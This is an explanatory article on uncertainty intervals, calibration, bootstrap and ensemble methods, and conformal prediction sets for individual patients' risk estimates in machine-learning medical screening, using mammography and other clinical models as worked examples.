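# Uncertainty intervals for individual patients in machine-learning screening, and their use in clinician review

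## Screening tools, risk scores and what an interval can describe

Screening examines people who have no diagnosis to find the few who need a closer look. Common examples are mammograms for breast cancer and photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Screening programmes increasingly run such images through machine-learning tools, which are trained on past cases with known outcomes to turn an image or a set of clinical measurements into a score for each patient. The score is usually a single number. An uncertainty interval puts a range around it to show a clinician how certain the score is for that patient, and a programme can use these ranges to choose which cases a clinician must read. *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare* (Chua, Kim and colleagues, 2023) separates two things that users of these tools need to know: how accurate the tool is in general,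 for which the vocabulary is more settled, and how much confidence each prediction deserves.

### From a mammogram to a decision

Transpara, a mammography tool that ScreenPoint Medical sells in Europe and the United States, is a typical case. It marks suspicious spots on the X-ray views of both breasts and gives the examination a raw score between 0 and 98. It also gives an exam score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of all examinations receive each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. An exam score of 10 therefore places a woman in the most suspicious-looking tenth, but neither that score nor a raw score of 90 means that she probably has cancer. Converting a score into an estimated risk, the probability of disease that a model gives one patient, requires checking what proportion of people with that score turned out to have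 the disease.

In a hypothetical screening programme, a model estimates breast cancer risk for each of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have the disease. The prevalence, or share of screened people who have the disease, is 0.8%. This is similar to the rate in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms, where the AI-supported arm had just under 8 cancers per 1,000 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 per 1,000 in that arm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports another 1.55 per 1,000 that came to light only after a clear screen. (These are called interval cancers because they appear between screening rounds; the name is unrelated to statistical intervals.)

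Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. It was 80.5% in the AI-supported arm, which would mean flagging about 64 of the 80 women with cancer. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. At the trial's 98.5%, about 149 of the 9,920 women without cancer would get a false alarm. Each figure is of little use without the other, because a tool that cleared all 10,000 women would be correct for 99.2% of them but have a sensitivity of zero.

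Those results belong to radiologists and software working together. For the software's own score, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where Transpara sorts scores into low (up to 42), intermediate (43 to 74) and elevated (75 and above). Most of the women had never had breast surgery and carried no biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave where they have taken tissue. Among them, a cut-off at 75 caught 49.4% of cancers and raised a false alarm for 2.7% of the women without cancer. A cut-off at 43 caught 92.1%, with false alarms for 35.6%. (A cancer counted if it turned up at screening or within a year, so slower ones are missing from these sums.)

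Once the score stands for an estimated risk, such a cut-off is the decision threshold, the risk above which a programme calls a patient for further examination. In the example of 10,000 women, using the same software, the higher cut-off finds about 40 cancers with 268 false alarms, and the lower one finds 74 with 3,532. Lowering the cut-off therefore finds 34 more cancers but adds 3,264 false alarms, or 96 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile is for the programme and the women in it to decide.

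A model's estimated risks also need to be calibrated, which means that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should have the disease. A model can be well calibrated for most people but not for some groups. In Ambinder and colleagues' main group, 13.6% of the women with an elevated score had cancer. The figure was 5.5% among women with earlier breast surgery and 4.9% among those with only a biopsy clip. The software seems to react to scars and clips. The vendor's expected rate for an elevated score is 167 cancers per 1,000, so a clinician who quoted it to a woman with a clip would overstate her risk more than threefold. Sensitivity at the lower cut-off stayed near 90% in every group, but the two smaller groups had only 21 and 20 cancers, so a difference would be hard to detect.

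### Risk, measurement, outcome

Suppose the model gives one of the 10,000 women an estimated risk of 5%. She either already has cancer or does not, so the 5% can only describe women whose mammograms look like hers. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, attribute this to the reference class problem, in which every patient belongs to countless groups and each added fact about her moves her into a new group with a different risk.

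Collecting more data of the usual kind cannot reveal individual risks within a group. Imrey and Dawid (2015) imagine two populations in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, a paper about predicting which offenders will be violent again. In one population, everybody has a 60% risk, while in the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers see one outcome per person, the two populations produce the same records, however many people they follow.

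An interval around the 5% is therefore an interval for a group's risk, and its width shows how precisely the model estimates that risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a 54-year-old with a head injury. CRASH, an online calculator, puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval exists because another sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different model. A model they built from only 500 heart attack patients put one person's risk of dying within 30 days at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. That interval is consistent with calling the patient either low-risk or high-risk.

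A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a patient's true value of some measured quantity, such as blood pressure. Suppose that systolic pressure in some group varies with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. With 100 patients, a researcher can estimate the group's average to within about 3 mmHg, and with 10,000 patients to within 0.3. But the range that will contain the next patient's reading 95 times in 100 stays at about 29 mmHg either way, because patients differ from one another and more data doesn't change that. Imrey and Dawid note that quadrupling a sample roughly halves the width of a confidence interval but barely changes a prediction interval.

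An interval can also describe the outcome itself, coded as 0 for no cancer and 1 for cancer. An interval meant to contain the truth 95 times in 100 cannot run from 1% to 30%, because that range includes neither 0 nor 1. If a woman's risk is below 5%, "no" alone is right often enough, and if it is above 95%, "yes" alone is. At any risk in between, the interval must include both 0 and 1, so a woman at 6% and a woman at 94% get the same answer, "either". Since only three answers are possible, it is simpler to list the outcomes that remain open. Such a list is called a prediction set, and a method called conformal prediction can build one from any model's scores.

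Confusing these objects has had consequences in court. In the dispute that Imrey and Dawid address, 35% of the 116 offenders in one risk category had reoffended. Some forensic psychologists gave an interval of 27% to 44% for the group, then put a sample size of one into the same formula to get an interval of 3% to 91% for the individual offender. They concluded that such instruments were close to meaningless for individuals. Imrey and Dawid object that shrinking the sample size does not change what the formula estimates, and that a single person either reoffends or does not. One person's outcome is uncertain, but a wide interval for the risk is the wrong way to express that. They give the example of a coin, where the risk of tails is known to be exactly 50% even though nobody can predict the next flip.

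### Doubt that data can reduce, and chance that stays

Statisticians call the uncertainty in a coin toss aleatoric. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing enough is epistemic, and more data would reduce it. Two of the 10,000 women can illustrate these two kinds.

One woman has an estimated risk of 50%, with an interval from 49% to 51%. The training data held thousands of mammograms like hers, and half of those women had cancer. Training on another hundred thousand mammograms would leave her estimate at 50%. She needs a biopsy, and the decision to offer one is easy even though the result is as likely to show cancer as not.

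The other woman has an estimated risk of 5%, but her risk could be as low as 1% or as high as 30%. The range may be this wide because she has an implant and the training data included few women like her. Training on data from more such women would narrow it. If the programme calls women back at a risk of 10% or more, she would not be called back at 5% but would be at 30%.

No single kind of interval flags both women. A rule that looks for wide intervals around the risk misses the woman at 50%, whose interval is very narrow. A prediction set at an error rate of 10% contains both answers for her, but for the woman at 5% it contains only "no" if it is based on the 5% alone, and it gives no sign of the 30%. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, show the spread that such a set hides in a small dataset on heart disease. They trained 1,000 models on resampled versions of the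 data. Two patients had average risks of 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first and 15.3 for the second. They would ask for more information about the second patient before deciding.

Barreñada and colleagues' evidence suggests that more data removes less of the epistemic part of the uncertainty than the definition implies. They estimated the risk of malignancy for each of 100 women with ovarian tumours using 59,400 models, built from 594 defensible recipes that differed in the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour or the hospital that supplied the patients. With a single recipe, the middle 95% of the estimates for an average woman spanned 22 percentage points when the models had 400 training patients and 4 points when they had 10,000. With all the recipes, the span fell only from 46 points to 39. Even with 10,000 training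 patients, about one model in nine disagreed with the majority on whether a woman's risk was above the 10% threshold for surgery. On average the models remained equally good at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones, so this disagreement would not have been visible in the usual accuracy figures. The larger training sets were synthetic, and 37% of the tumours were malignant. With a rare disease the spans would be smaller, though a threshold can still fall inside them.

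The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less clear than it looks. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is no longer pure chance to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the split depends on the model in use. Similarly, the biopsy resolves uncertainty that looked like chance for the woman at 50%. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind is collected, yet disappears after one observation of a different kind. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the two words for so many different quantities that the words no longer support clear thinking. In screening, it is more practical to ask whether data from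 more patients like her would help or whether she needs a different test.

### Release, flag and defer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, sort patients into three routes. A patient whose prediction set contains only "no" is released without clinician review, and one whose set contains only "yes" is flagged for urgent attention. If the set contains both answers or, occasionally, neither, the case is deferred to ordinary review. The review rate is the share of all cases that a clinician must read. Li and colleagues count flags as well as deferrals towards it, because urgent cases also take up clinicians' time and leaving them out would create what they call a "workload loophole".

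Plain cut-offs on the score can do the same sorting. Suppose that a programme released every woman with a low score, deferred the intermediate ones and flagged the elevated ones. With the rates that Ambinder and colleagues found in their main group, the 10,000 women would divide like this:

| Route | Women | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 308 | 40 | 268 |
| Defer | 3,298 | 34 | 3,264 |
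| Release | 6,394 | 6 | 6,388 |

The review rate is 36%. No one looks at the mammograms of six of the 80 women with cancer, so the release miss rate is 7.5%.

"Human in the loop" here means that a clinician must read the flagged and deferred cases before anyone makes a decision about them. People also use the phrase for looser arrangements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, covers triage, where the score determines how radiologists read an examination or whether they read it at all, software that replaces one radiologist's vote, and software whose marks a radiologist sees while reading. In MASAI, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so at least one person read every examination. The Johns Hopkins radiologists also read all of theirs and were free to ignore the score, so the six released cancers in the table are a projection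 from their data.

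## Uncertainty intervals for a patient's estimated risk

Developers can calculate an interval around a patient's estimated risk by using a formula, refitting the model many times, or doing a Bayesian analysis. The formula suits logistic regression, which many medical risk calculators use.

### The formula for logistic regression

Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a patient to get the log-odds, or logit, of disease, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, work through a model that predicts foot ulcers over two years in people with diabetes. The log-odds are −3.81 for a patient with none of three risk factors. They rise by 1.11 if the patient cannot feel a nylon filament against the foot, by 0.70 if a foot pulse is missing and by 1.95 if the patient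 has had an ulcer or amputation before. A patient with all three has log-odds of −0.05, which is a risk of 49%.

Each of those four numbers is an estimate that would have come out differently in another sample. The fitting software also reports V, a table holding the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. To find the variance of one patient's log-odds, multiply each entry of V by the two patient values that match its row and column, then add up the results. In matrix notation this is x′Vx, where x lists the patient's values (here 1, 1, 1, 1, with the first 1 standing for the starting value). The 95% interval for the log-odds is

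logit(p) ± 1.96 × √(x′Vx)

and the last step turns both ends back into probabilities.

In a study of 453 people, the variance for the patient with all three signs is about 0.20, and its square root is 0.45. The interval extends 0.88 either side of the patient's log-odds of −0.05, from −0.93 to 0.83, which corresponds to a risk between 28% and 70%. The most common kind of patient, with none of the signs, has a risk of 2.2% and an interval from about 1% to 4%. Because the interval is calculated on the log-odds scale, the risks at its ends can never fall below 0 or rise above 1, and an interval around a small risk extends further above it than below. The head-injury calculator CRASH is also a logistic regression, and its interval of 47.7% to 69.3% around a risk of 59% corresponds to a log-odds of 0.36, plus or minus 0.45.

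The formula assumes that the developers chose their predictors in advance. If they tried twenty and kept the best six, V omits the uncertainty from that selection and the interval is too narrow. Many machine-learning models have no such formula.

### Refitting on resampled patients

The bootstrap works for any kind of model. From a dataset of 500 patients, a computer draws 500 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all. It reruns the whole model-building recipe on this sample, including any choice of predictors, and uses the new model to estimate the risk of the patient in question. After a thousand rounds that patient has a thousand estimated risks, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval. (*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*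 (2026) uses the term "empirical prediction interval width" for the distance between them, although the range is not a prediction interval in the sense defined earlier.)

In their *BMJ* paper, Riley and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate the wide interval around the heart attack patient's 24% risk. They had built the model behind that estimate from 500 people, only 35 of whom had died. They also built a model from all 40,830 people in the dataset, 2,851 of whom had died, and ran 10,000 bootstrap rounds for each model on the same five patients. The smaller model's estimates were far less stable, and the researchers concluded that it could not inform decisions for some patients.

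Refitting can also change the best single estimate. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the bootstrap estimates have a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%. Riley and colleagues would use the mean and advise against the biopsy. They prefer the mean because, in decision theory, the expected benefit of a biopsy rises in proportion to the risk, so only the average of the distribution matters.

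That reasoning is sound if the distribution represents what the evidence implies about the man's risk, as a Bayesian one does, but it is weaker for a bootstrap. The refitted models' estimates of his risk are on average 0.4 percentage points below the original model's. The standard bootstrap correction for bias would treat this gap as a sign that the fitting method understates his risk, and would raise the estimate to 5.5%. Because he is so close to the threshold, whether he has a biopsy depends on which method the statistician chooses.

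The width of an interval can be useful even when only the average matters for today's decision. Gerds and Kattan, in a textbook on medical risk prediction, doubt the value of confidence intervals around predicted risks, mainly because they are hard to interpret. Riley and colleagues answer that the width shows how strong the evidence behind the estimate is, and so whether to look for more before acting. If 60% of a patient's risk distribution lies below the threshold and 40% above it, another test may be worthwhile. A programme can also use this overlap to decide which cases a clinician reviews.

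### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of the model's coefficients are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, an updated distribution for the same coefficients. To get an interval for a patient's risk, a computer draws several thousand sets of coefficients from the posterior, calculates the risk under each, and takes the middle 95% of those risks.

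The calculation resembles the bootstrap, but the resulting interval has a different meaning. Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the patient's risk lies inside it. Most people misread ordinary confidence intervals this way. The prior can influence the result when data are scarce. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which Fanconi and colleagues used this approach to predict which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi and colleagues suggested gathering more information on anyone whose interval crossed a 20% threshold, and found that the estimates were less certain for Black patients than for other groups.

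Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large neural network. Variational inference, a common approximation, replaces it with a simpler distribution, and Kompa and colleagues warn that this tends to understate the uncertainty.

### Neural networks: ensembles and dropout

Developers of image models mostly use ensembles or dropout instead. For a deep ensemble, they train several copies of one network, often five or ten, on the same data but from different random starting weights. They average the copies' outputs to estimate the risk and use the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty.

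Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Dropout sampling continues this during prediction, so passing the same image through the network 50 times gives 50 slightly different risks. This requires training only one network, whereas an ensemble requires training several. But *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on where the dropout layers are in the network and on the number of passes, with little gain after 20 to 30. The spread of the risks therefore depends partly on design choices unrelated to the patient.

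An ensemble's spread is also not a bootstrap interval. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) stresses that all the networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same training set, so their disagreement cannot show how training on a different sample of patients would have changed the estimate. Many developers of medical image software reuse networks from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data, and report their disagreement as if it came from a deep ensemble. This can overstate the uncertainty when a rare condition is missing from some parts.

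In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) compared uncertainty methods on skin images from 18 sources, with a test set of 5,920. The average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points for an ensemble of five, 3.5 for a plain network and 4.3 for dropout. When they set aside the fifth of images about which the ensemble was least certain, its error rate fell from 7.4% to 2.5%. The plain network's confidence was nearly as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.881 against the ensemble's 0.889 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a 2026 review of work on bodily signals, reaches a similar view, recommending ensembles but noting that an ordinary network's probabilities are often already quite good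 estimates of uncertainty.

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, tested four models that predict side effects, survival and tumour control after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. With ensembles or dropout, removing the half of patients with the least certain predictions raised the accuracy of the model for swallowing problems from about 80% to over 90%. The methods did not reliably improve the calibration of the estimated risks. For dry mouth, the calibration error was 0.15 for the plain network and 0.18 for both ensembles and dropout, although the margins of error overlapped.

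They also retrained every model on growing numbers of patients. If the spread between networks reflected a lack of data, it should have shrunk as patients were added, but it did so only for the ensemble that predicted dry mouth. The training sets never exceeded a thousand patients, so the spread might still shrink for the others with more data. Even so, a clinician should not read an ensemble's spread as the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove.

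Both studies tested whether uncertain predictions are wrong more often, which is useful for choosing cases to review. Neither could test whether an interval contains the patient's risk 95 times in 100, because a real patient's risk cannot be observed, only the outcome. Such a test requires simulated patients, whose risks are known.

### How many similar patients stand behind an estimate

An interval can also be restated as a number of people. If a doctor followed N patients who were all alike and counted how many had the disease, the variance of that proportion would be p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's estimate and solving for N gives the effective sample size:

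N = p(1 − p) / variance of the estimated risk

A risk of 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points has an effective sample size of 0.09/0.0009, or 100 similar patients. Of the two women compared earlier, the one at 50%, with an interval from 49% to 51%, has an effective sample size of about 9,600, and the one at 5%, with an interval from 1% to 30%, has about 23. The effective sample size is about 77 for CRASH's estimate of 59% and only about 11 for the small heart attack model's estimate of 24%.

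A model's estimate for a patient also depends on data from people who are only partly similar to that patient. In the foot ulcer study of 453 people, fewer than ten would have all three warning signs, but the effective sample size for such a patient is 20, because people with one or two of the signs also help determine the model's weights.

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended the measure to machine learning. They trained five types of model on the same 23,034 American heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. All five ranked patients who died above those who survived almost equally well, with scores of 0.82 or 0.83 in patients from other countries, but their effective sample sizes were very different.

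| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

The random forest's estimate for a typical patient was thus about as unstable as a proportion calculated from four people. Thomassen and colleagues had run the forest on default settings to save computing time, so a tuned forest might do better. The highest figure for logistic regression exceeds the number of patients in the study. Values this high occur only at extremely low risks, where the assumed shape of the equation makes the estimate very precise.

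The ranking in the table does not show that logistic regression gives the most accurate risk estimates. The measure assumes that the model is correct, and a rigid equation changes little from sample to sample, whether or not it fits. A flexible model is less stable, but that may be worth accepting if the real relationship is complicated.

The figures also depend on a reliable variance estimate. Thomassen and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated patients whose true risks they had set. The ordinary bootstrap greatly overstated the random forest's effective sample size and understated the neural network's. A parametric bootstrap, which keeps the patients' characteristics and generates new outcomes from the fitted model, came closer for all five models. Researchers widely use the ordinary bootstrap, but statistical theory does not guarantee that it works for many machine-learning models,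 especially tree-based ones.

### Choosing a sample size for a given width

Developers can estimate the interval widths before they collect any data. The usual minimum sample size only ensures that the model gets the overall risk about right and does not overfit badly. For the foot ulcer model, this takes 453 people, about 27 of whom would develop an ulcer. Riley and colleagues add a calculation for individuals, which separates V into the number of patients and the information that an average patient contributes. Doubling the number of patients halves the variance, so a developer can calculate the sample size needed for a target width.

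The foot ulcer study would need 9,126 people to narrow every patient's interval to 10 percentage points or less. For the patient with all three signs, the variance would fall from 0.20 to 0.01 and the interval would narrow from 28%–70% to about 44%–54%. This may not be worth the money, because if doctors offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, that patient gets it either way. Riley and colleagues judge that 453 people are enough for that threshold. If the treatment were expensive and the threshold were 20%, the important patients would be those with a past ulcer and no other sign, whose risk is about 13%. Narrowing their intervals to 15 points would take 1,224 people.

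The choice of predictors also affects fairness. In a second example, which estimated the risk of kidney injury in intensive care patients, the average interval was 17 points wide with the minimum sample of 511 people and under 3 points wide with all 20,413 available. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the model, the minimum sample rose to 795 people. At that size, the average width was 13 points for White patients and 35 for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the data. Without ethnicity, the widths were about equal across groups, but that model assumes ethnicity makes no difference once the other predictors are known. If that assumption is wrong, the narrower intervals for Asian patients are centred on the wrong risk.

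All of this requires a rough guess at the finished model and assumes an ordinary logistic regression. More flexible methods usually need more people.

### What refitting cannot reveal

The intervals described so far come from repeating or assuming a single recipe, so they leave out the spread between recipes that the ovarian tumour study measured. For one patient in that study, Barreñada and colleagues found that the middle 95% of the estimates from all the recipes covered almost the entire scale from 0 to 1, even with 10,000 training patients. A hospital that receives a single finished model does not see this spread. The researchers nevertheless argue that the model can be worth using, because a strategy can benefit patients as a group even when another equally good model would lead to different decisions for some of them.

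Errors that every refit shares are harder to detect. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gaps in current methods, trains an ensemble on artificial data with almost no noise. Where all the networks are wrong in the same way, their predictions agree, so the measured model uncertainty stays low and the error looks like random noise in the data. The same paper argues that the bootstrap, dropout and Bayesian priors also bias models towards certain predictions and so have the same weakness.

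Koole and colleagues saw this happen with real images. Uncertainty generally rose with the number of other methods that got an image wrong, but on images that all the others got wrong, uncertainty dropped and overconfidence peaked. They also noticed, without measuring the effect, that nearly all the harmless lesions the networks were most certain about carried a clinician's measuring marker. A network that learns to associate the marker with harmless lesions will do so again on every refit, and its interval for a marked melanoma could be narrow and close to zero. If only uncertain cases were sent to a clinician, that melanoma would not be reviewed.

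Poor calibration is easier to find, but only if someone checks for it. Riley and colleagues show results from testing a breast cancer recurrence model on new patients. Among women with an estimated risk of 20%, the 95% interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%. A bootstrap on the original data could have given each of these women a tight interval around 20% that excluded the group's actual risk. But the check on new patients groups women only by their estimated risk and ignores their other differences.

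### Whether a patient has one true risk

An interval can contain or miss a patient's risk only if the patient has a true risk. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. A patient with characteristics x has an underlying probability of the event, and chance then determines whether the event happens. On this view, an interval is good if it captures that probability. Simulations such as Thomassen and colleagues' rely on the same assumption, because researchers have to set each patient's risk before they can check whether a method recovers it.

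*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues that people do not have true individual risks. Valid models often give very different estimates for the same person. This disagreement could be attributed to statistical noise if people had true risks, but the paper shows that there is no unique way to divide a population's risk among its members. *On Individual Risk* (2014) argues that the reference class problem seems to undermine any definition of individual risk that starts from group frequencies, and Barreñada and colleagues state that truly individual risks do not exist.

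The disagreement is mostly about which inputs x should include. Once a model's inputs and the population are fixed, the share of people with those inputs who have the disease is a definite quantity, and an interval can contain it or miss it. But no data can settle whether one list of inputs is the right one. Suppose a model using only the mammogram gives a woman a risk of 5%, with an interval from 4% to 6%, and another model, which also uses her family history, gives 9%, with an interval from 8% to 10%. Both can be correct, because they describe different groups to which she belongs, so more data would not make the intervals overlap.

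A doctor could interpret a 10% risk of stroke as a physical tendency in the patient or as the degree of belief that the evidence supports. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* argues that the problem of choosing a reference group arises under every interpretation of probability.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure one person's probability, but anyone with enough data can measure the average outcome in a large group and reject a model whose predictions for that group do not match. If two models disagree about that group's average risk, the outcomes will count against at least one of them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a real problem, because a user can choose a method that is calibrated on the groups of interest. In breast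 screening, one such group would be women with a biopsy clip, for whom an elevated Transpara score means a lower risk than it does for most women.

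## Prediction sets and prediction intervals for a patient's outcome

Nobody can observe a patient's risk, but her outcome usually becomes known, so developers can check claims about outcomes against past cases. Conformal prediction uses such cases to guarantee a limit on how often its prediction sets are wrong. It requires a calibration set of labelled cases kept out of the model's training, and an error rate, α, which is the share of patients whose set may miss the true outcome. Coverage is the share whose set contains it. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) credits Gammerman, Vovk and their research group with developing the method in the 1990s. Most developers now use a version from 2002 called split conformal prediction.

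### The split conformal algorithm

1. Train a model on one group of patients and then leave it unchanged.
2. Take n other patients with known diagnoses. Give each the score s = 1 − p(true label), where p(true label) is the probability that the model assigned to the diagnosis the patient turned out to have.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
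4. For a new patient, calculate 1 − p for every possible label. The prediction set contains each label whose score is no larger than the threshold.

A high score means the diagnosis fits the model's estimate poorly. A calibration patient who has the disease but whose estimated risk was 20% scores 0.80, and a healthy patient with the same estimate scores 0.20. With 99 calibration patients and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

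The proof of coverage depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all 100 are drawn at random from one population. If all 100 are ranked by score from lowest to highest, using the new patient's true diagnosis to compute hers, she is equally likely to have any rank, so she has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. If she is, at most 89 calibration patients rank ahead of her. The 90th smallest calibration score is then at least as large as hers, so step 4 puts her true diagnosis in the set. The clinic doesn't know that diagnosis, but step 4 tries every label, including the true one.

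In general, the coverage is at least k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α because k rounds up. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% here. Ties can only raise the coverage. The "+ 1" counts the new patient along with the calibration patients. With ten calibration patients, leaving it out would make the threshold the ninth smallest score instead of the tenth, and the coverage could fall to 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than nine calibration patients, a 90% guarantee is possible only if every set contains every label.

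Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data badly, but the poor fit results in large sets. A model that gave everybody a risk of 50% would produce the set "yes or no" for every patient. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that only the calibration set has to be exchangeable with the new cases, so a hospital could buy a model trained abroad and calibrate it on its own patients. The calibration set must exclude patients used to train the model, because the model usually fits them better than it will fit new ones, which would make their scores too small and the threshold too low.

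Holding patients back for calibration leaves fewer for training. The original method, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both purposes, but it has to retrain the model for every possible label of every new patient, which is impractical for an image network.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it averages over patients and over calibration sets and makes no promise about any one patient.

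### What the four possible sets mean

Two labels give four possible sets, and the threshold determines which can occur. The table uses two thresholds that might have resulted from the 99 calibration patients' data.

| Set | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.35 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" only | Risk below 30% | Risk of 35% or less | The method rules out disease at this error rate |
| "Yes" only | Risk above 70% | Risk of 65% or more | The method rules out health at this error rate |
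| Both | Risk from 30% to 70% | Never | The method can rule out neither |
| Neither | Never | Risk between 35% and 65% | Neither label fits well enough to keep |

A prediction set can be empty, even though the patient must either have the disease or not. This happens when the model is more accurate than the chosen error rate requires. A threshold of 0.35 means that the model gave at least 65% probability to the true diagnosis for 90 of the 99 calibration patients. Naming the likelier diagnosis for everyone would therefore have been wrong for at most nine of them, which is within the allowed 10%. The low threshold leaves some patients without any label, and each empty set counts as a miss. In a breast cancer dataset that *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) analyses with a related method, almost 19% of the sets were empty and none contained both labels. A lower error rate raises the threshold,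 and no set can be empty once the threshold reaches 0.50.

A patient with an estimated risk of 50% therefore gets "both" at the first threshold and "neither" at the second. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats either result as a refusal to predict, and the triage rule described earlier sends her case to ordinary review either way. Hullman and colleagues observe that a set also doesn't indicate how credible each of its labels is.

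With this score and two labels, conformal prediction amounts to using data from calibration patients to set two cut-offs on the estimated risk. If the disease is rare, almost all of these patients are healthy and the cut-offs mostly reflect them, so screening programmes need a separate threshold for each disease class.

### A fatty liver model

Clinical applications of conformal prediction were scarce until recently. Vazquez and Facelli (*Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, 2022) searched the literature in April 2021 and found 14 applications, most of them done without input from practising clinicians.

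A newer example is *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (Zhang, 2026), which used health check records from Guangzhou, China. Ultrasound had found the disease in 38.6% of the main group. The model, a sum of 800 small decision trees, estimated each person's risk from 14 measurements such as waist circumference and liver enzymes. Zhang trained it on 1,312 people, calibrated it on 437 and tested it on 850, of whom 412 came from a third centre with different laboratory equipment. At a target error rate of 10%, the prediction sets included the true label for 91.3% of the people tested and contained 1.12 labels on average.

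A single threshold can produce sets with both labels or empty sets, but not both kinds, so an average set size of 1.12 means that about 12% of people, or roughly 102, got both labels. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all of the misses, about 74, were among the 748 people who got a single label, and about 9.9% of those single labels were wrong. Among people with diabetes the average was 1.21, so about one in five got both labels, compared with one in ten of the others.

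Zhang motivates the method with two patients who both have an estimated risk of 72%, though one estimate is more certain than the other. These sets are the same for both patients because, like the set for the woman at 5% in the earlier example, they depend only on the estimated risk.

Two of Zhang's statistical claims are also doubtful. Zhang says that an empty set marks an outlier and occurs with a probability of at most α/(n + 1), about 1 in 4,400 here. Empty sets actually occur for patients whose predicted probability is near 50%, and their share can approach the full error rate. Zhang also reports that coverage never fell below 90% in 1,000 repeats with freshly drawn calibration sets, and takes this as agreement with the theorem, but the theorem is about average coverage over calibration sets. With 437 cases, chance alone should move coverage by about a percentage point in either direction,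 so it is odd that none of the repeats fell below 90% when about a hundred would be expected to.

### Several diagnoses: the cervical smear study

Prediction sets are more informative when there are more than two possible answers. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient who might have disease A, B, C or D, and whose prediction set at a 5% error rate contains only B and D. The doctor can then choose tests that distinguish between those two. Because the method fixes the coverage in advance, they judge a conformal predictor by the size of its sets, and smaller sets are better.

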